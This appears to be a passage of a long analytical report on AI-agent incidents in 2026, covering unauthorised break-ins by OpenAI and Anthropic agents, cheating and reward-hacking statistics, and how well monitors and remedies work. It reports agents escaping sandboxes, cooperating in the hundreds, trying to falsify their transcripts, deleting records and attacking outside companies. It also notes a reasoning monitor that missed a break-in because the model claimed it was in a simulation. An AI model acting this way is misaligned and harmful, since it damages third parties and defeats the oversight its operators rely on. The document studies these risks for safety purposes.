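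According to OpenAI's report, the delay let the agents keep using administrator access until 4 July. They had first gained it on 26 June, one day before the alert, and lost it because they used the store so heavily that it stopped working. Lighter use might have gone unnoticed for longer. The lucky manager in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment attracted no criticism because nothing broke, and OpenAI's staff similarly didn't start a full investigation until the store stopped working.

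The delay may also have made later agents worse. OpenAI says that the HPIM agents behind the July board had been trained while agents could use an earlier board and reach the internet through the store. When it later reviewed one of HPIM's training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level. The more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, had risen sharply, which someone watching only the overall rate would have missed.

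The restart on 7 July is the closest parallel to Davis-Besse. OpenAI reported the main flaw to the store's developer within a day, but the lesson about the agents' behaviour was lost. A lesson about behaviour was also lost at Babcock & Wilcox, where Dunn's memo concerned what operators would do when they misread the water level. Three Mile Island came eighteen months after Davis-Besse. At OpenAI, the first agents in the investigators' records started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and some were passing notes again within about 20 hours.

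### The cost of false alarms

Davis-Besse looks like an obvious warning partly because Three Mile Island followed it. Reactors had many other faults in the 1970s that never led to a disaster, and a company that expected one after every fault would have been wrong nearly every time.

Too many warnings can be dangerous. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Thorough inquiries are also expensive. The independent inquiry into what happened in July used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, and nobody could spend that much on every odd file an agent leaves behind.

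A simple rule helps to decide when to act. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a warning, *p* the probability that the warning is genuine, *L* the loss if it is genuine and nobody acts, and *r* the share of that loss that acting would prevent. Acting is worthwhile if

*C* < *p* × *r* × *L*

This is Learned Hand's formula with *r* added, because a precaution may only partly work. Suppose that pausing a test run costs $200,000 and would prevent 80% of a $50 million loss. The pause saves $40 million if the warning is genuine, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.5%. Staff should therefore pause even if they expect 99 out of 100 such warnings to be false.

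If only one alert in 1,000 is genuine, pausing for all of them is a bad policy, but staff can check each alert before deciding whether to pause. Suppose a check costs $2,000 and confirms 90% of genuine alerts and 5% of false ones. The table uses these invented figures to compare three policies over 1,000 alerts.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of pauses | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
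| Ignore every alert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause for every alert | 0 | $200 million | $40 million | −$160 million |
| Check first, then pause if the check finds something | $2 million | about $10 million | $36 million | about $24 million |

Checking first works because it changes *p*. An alert has a 0.1% chance of being genuine before the check, which is below the threshold, and about a 1.8% chance if the check doesn't rule it out, which is well above the threshold. Staff would need to know in advance that about 50 of the 51 pauses would still be for false alarms, or they would soon conclude that the checks were useless.

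The result depends heavily on *L*. If the loss were $5 million instead of $50 million, checking first would cost about $9 million more than it saved. The formula doesn't include the damage done by the last incident. That damage matters only as evidence about *p* and *L*, and it is poor evidence when it was low only by luck.

By the time OpenAI's staff gave their advice on 27 June, responders had already traced the alert to the agents, so the checking stage was over. With the invented costs above, a one-in-200 chance of this leading to a serious break-in would have justified a pause. The real costs may have been quite different, since stopping a large evaluation can delay a model's release. But the staff could have paused just that run, rather than the whole programme, for long enough to find out what the agents had gained access to.

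## What a series of incidents can show about the trajectory

One incident can be a good reason to act, but only a series can show the trajectory, which is how the frequency and potential harm of such incidents are changing.

A series of incidents is evidence that things are getting worse only if such a series is more likely when they are getting worse than when they aren't. Suppose two serious incidents became public in the first half of a year and four in the second. If the true rate is steady at two per half-year, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events, gives a 9% chance of exactly four. If the rate has doubled to four, the chance is 20%. The four incidents therefore favour a doubling over a steady rate by only about two to one.

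Now suppose that investigators also searched harder in the second half and found twice as large a share of the incidents as in the first. They would then find four incidents on average if the rate was steady and eight if it doubled. The chance of finding exactly four is 20% if the rate was steady and 6% if it doubled, so the same count is now evidence against a doubling, by more than three to one.

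Real incidents are often not independent, which further weakens a series as evidence. Anthropic has found four cases in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a mistake had left each connected to the internet. We can learn less from four incidents with similar origins than from four unrelated ones.

### Why the number of reports misleads

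The number of incidents that the public hears about is the product of four quantities:

reported incidents = runs × incidents per run × share found × share disclosed

In this invented example, the rate per run halves between spring and autumn, yet reports rise sixfold.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 20 | 10 |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 40 |
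| Share that developers find | 50% | 75% |
| Share of those that they disclose | 40% | 80% |
| Reported incidents | 4 | 24 |

Actual incidents doubled because people ran four times as many agents, even though the rate per run fell. A company choosing an agent for one job would care most about the rate, but people whose systems the agents might break into would care more about the total.

Anthropic's searches show how much an incident rate can depend on which runs are counted. According to Willison (2026), agents broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review, or one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a seventh case among runs that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe, which makes the rate about one in 69 million. The rate fell nearly three-thousandfold, mainly because Anthropic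 added hundreds of millions of transcripts that showed no sign of internet access. A more useful rate would count only runs in which the agent had a chance to do harm.

Closer inspection can also raise the reported rate of incidents. One early audit of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study that audited 1,518 runs individually and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when models were given no instruction against it. The three audits covered different models and did not all count the same thing, so the more than hundredfold difference between the lowest and highest rates is not a reliable measure of how much cheating increased.

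Publicity affects the count too. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, 94% more than in June. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins that month, many more people than usual were probably looking for misbehaviour and reporting it.

One study tried to allow for this by comparing credible reports of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its users' wishes, with online discussion of it. According to oracore.dev's summary in *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, reports rose 4.9-fold from October 2025 to March 2026, while discussion rose only 1.7-fold. If reports had only kept pace with discussion, they would have risen 1.7-fold too, so something else must explain the remaining, nearly threefold rise. Worse behaviour could explain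 it, but so could growth in the number of agents in use.

A count of incidents also gives trivial and terrible cases equal weight. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from users. It classifies 40.7% of them as describing no real damage and 3.4%, or 121 reports, as severe. Those shares may be off, because someone who has lost a database is more likely to post about it than someone whose agent ignored a small request.

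### The record for 2026

The table lists the main known cases in which agents under test acted against outside systems without permission.

| When it happened | When it became public | What the agents did | Did several agents cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 September | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | No |
| April or later | 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | No |
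| April or later | 30 July | Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | No |
| April or later | 30 July | An internal Anthropic model broke into one company's application, then stopped | No |
| May to early July | 4 September | OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a message board | Yes |
| July | 16 July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes, about 700 |
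| 25 to 28 July | By 5 August | Agents in AISI's tests took 19 actions against real people and organisations | Some did |

All seven of these cases became public within two months, but at least three had begun before the attack on Hugging Face. Willison writes that OpenAI's disclosure inspired Anthropic to check its own records, so part of the summer's surge in reported incidents came from more searching. The timing of the reports therefore doesn't show that agents had suddenly become dangerous.

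The severity of these cases is also hard to judge. Anthropic's internal model stopped once it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations in the three cases disclosed in July had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them. Hugging Face noticed within about two days, but it was facing hundreds of agents, and a single agent is easier to miss.

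In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions to reach data, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The report is part of an effort to publish such findings more often, which will raise the number of known incidents and lower their average severity even if agents behave as before.

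Other developers have had similar incidents. In *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, Morris includes Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers whose models have crossed the boundaries of recent tests and interacted with real systems. This makes it less likely that one company's mistakes explain all the incidents.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides a longer record. Its June 2026 version lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions, but the list can't show how common such cases are. METR took 21 of the 44 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, so nearly half the list is there because Anthropic was open about its incidents. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies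 never noticed or reported.

The list is more useful for judging severity. METR scores each case on how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived, using tiers based on how much oversight would be needed to catch or stop it. No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its records. But in July, OpenAI's agents tried hard to falsify their own transcripts and got one method to work. Cotra considers the Hugging Face incident far more severe than anything previously on METR's list.

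Such a jump in the worst known case is stronger evidence than a rising count, but it can mislead. If one incident in 100 is very severe, there is a 39% chance of finding at least one such case among 50 known incidents and an 87% chance among 200. The worst known case will therefore tend to become more severe as the list grows, even if agents aren't changing. To find a trend, researchers need to give successive models the same test.

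### Agents can do more

METR does this for capability by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

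The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons are less certain. If METR's estimates of human times are consistently too high or too low by about as much as one person's time differs from another's, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

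It is harder to say what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that saying how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which each step is the same size, as on a thermometer, and that no measure of AI capability has that property. A tenfold longer horizon therefore doesn't mean ten times as much ability to do damage.

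Models are also improving unevenly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Training works best on tasks whose results a program can check. Much of hacking is easy to check, since an agent that tries to break into a system usually finds out at once whether it succeeded. So models' poor judgement on open-ended research is little reason to expect them to be worse at hacking.

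### Some agents cheat much less

Current models vary widely in their propensity to cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

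Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the summer's best-known incidents. Their ranking doesn't rule out a recurrence of those incidents, because an agent may handle storage space well and still behave badly when stuck on a hacking test.

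The tracker also gives only a weak sign of improvement. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Anthropic has more direct evidence from a simulated test based on one of its own incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5 seems to have been an unusually bad starting point. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which they were, and nobody knows how often they would act harmfully on the real internet.

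Tests of single agents can also badly understate what a group will do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

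These experiments fill part of a gap in the July transcripts by comparing agents that saw a peer's method with agents that didn't. They also show why a very low rate of cheating per agent may not protect a large group. If each of 256 agents has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, and the others may then copy it.

### When expected harm rises although cheating falls

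More capable agents that cheat less often can be safer or more dangerous overall. In the invented example below, cheating falls from 10% of runs to 1%, but people run five times as many agents, each cheat is ten times as likely to lead to a break-in, and each break-in costs twice as much.

| | Last year | This year | This year, with monitors that stop 95% of break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 5 million | 5 million |
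| Runs with cheating | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Cheats that lead to a break-in | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected break-ins | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Average damage | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $10 million | $0.5 million |

Without monitors, expected harm rises tenfold although agents cheat a tenth as often, because the other three changes together multiply it by 100 (5 × 10 × 2). Cheating would have had to fall a hundredfold to keep expected harm level. With effective monitors, expected harm falls instead, even though the agents behave no better.

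The least certain figure is the share of cheats that lead to a break-in, because nobody has measured how it changes as models improve. It may not stay constant. In the Dreadnode study that Kouremetis describes, the strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers towards probing the surrounding infrastructure. If that shift made each remaining cheat more than about four times as likely to do damage, the instructions would have raised expected harm.

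### What "halfway to a takeover" could mean

Cotra thinks the trajectory is alarming. She writes that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the July incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The article's subtitle says July might be the last warning shot.

Cotra's comparison places earlier reward hacks, the July incident and a takeover on a single line. It isn't a claim that a takeover has a 50% chance of happening. The July incident's position on the line depends on the scale. Suppose an earlier reward hack cost $1,000, the July incident $10 million, and a takeover $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The July incident is then 0.00001% of the way to a takeover in dollars, but four steps out of eleven, or 36% of the way, in factors of ten.

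Cotra was thinking of the agents' motives and what they achieved, not of cost. One could list what a takeover would require and count how much of it appeared in July. The agents acted without instructions, escaped isolation, cooperated in their hundreds, tried to falsify records and entered another company's systems. They did not seek control for its own sake, survive a determined effort to remove them, or gain enough power to resist a government. By that count "more than half" is defensible, but the missing items are probably the hardest. METR thought the agents on its list were far from able to keep an unauthorised operation running against a serious attempt to shut it down.

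Even if July was the halfway point, the second half could take longer than the first if the remaining steps are harder, or less time if AI helps develop better AI. Cotra expects capabilities to keep advancing extremely fast.

Cotra's own forecasts show how hard it is to predict the timing. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached an estimated 12 hours soon afterwards, and in March Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. However, METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but the forecast may have been better than Cotra thought in March.

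Cotra's warning that July might be the last of its kind is hard to check. One reason to believe it is that more capable agents might hide what they do, which fits Cotra's forecast that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A year without reported incidents could then mean that agents had become safer or harder to catch, so it would be good evidence of safety only where monitors would probably have noticed an incident.

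Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect a slower process. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable results and its abilities on open-ended ones. A takeover would presumably involve many open-ended tasks, such as winning allies and responding to governments, so this gap is a reason to doubt that July was halfway.

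In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, security researcher Hamiel (2026) also asks for perspective. Hamiel agrees that AI is making real advances in offensive hacking, but points out that the world is complex and such advances often don't have the effects people expect.

Slow adoption of AI agents limits the access that people give them. If hospitals and banks take years to connect agents to their systems, agents will have little authority there to misuse. But Hugging Face never gave OpenAI's agents access, and the agents reached it from inside a company that was already running tens of thousands of them. Stopping agents from taking access they weren't given requires good security. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't rely on slow adoption alone, and call society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected defence.

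Cotra and these writers could therefore agree about next year's incidents but disagree about what they imply. The main question is whether agents that get into more systems can turn that access into lasting power before people respond. The July agents provide little evidence on this because they never tried to do it.

### Whether OpenAI's remedies are working

OpenAI's remedies are at different stages. The table gives their status as of 26 August, when OpenAI described them, and the main published evidence on each.

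| Remedy | Status | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents' written reasoning | In force for the more capable models | On the July transcripts, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Automatic alerts and a rule on when to pause | In force | OpenAI gives no results |
| Stronger isolation of sandboxes and networks | Partly in place | OpenAI gives no results |
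| Training agents to stop safely and distrust unauthorised instructions | Under way | Later OpenAI models cheat rarely in Gray Swan's tests, but the cause is unclear |
| Fully automatic shutdown for severe cases | Planned | None yet |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many other research projects had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. The pause gave staff time to make repairs, but it could not show whether the repairs worked.

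The evidence for monitoring is the strongest, but Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents and the results were less reassuring. One set of monitors that reviews agents' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A developer that relies on written reasoning therefore needs a second check that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

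Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a system. When the system detects an attempt to escape a test or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach outside systems. Models did exploit mistakes staff had made in setting up the sandboxes, but none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere.

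Catching one agent that cheats may not stop others that have already seen what it did. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* leaves open whether the changes are enough to prevent another incident like July's. An autumn without one wouldn't settle the question. If such incidents had been happening once every six months on average, a gap of four and a half months would occur about 47% of the time even if the changes did nothing. Such a gap would be even more likely while OpenAI was running fewer of the tests that led to the July attack.
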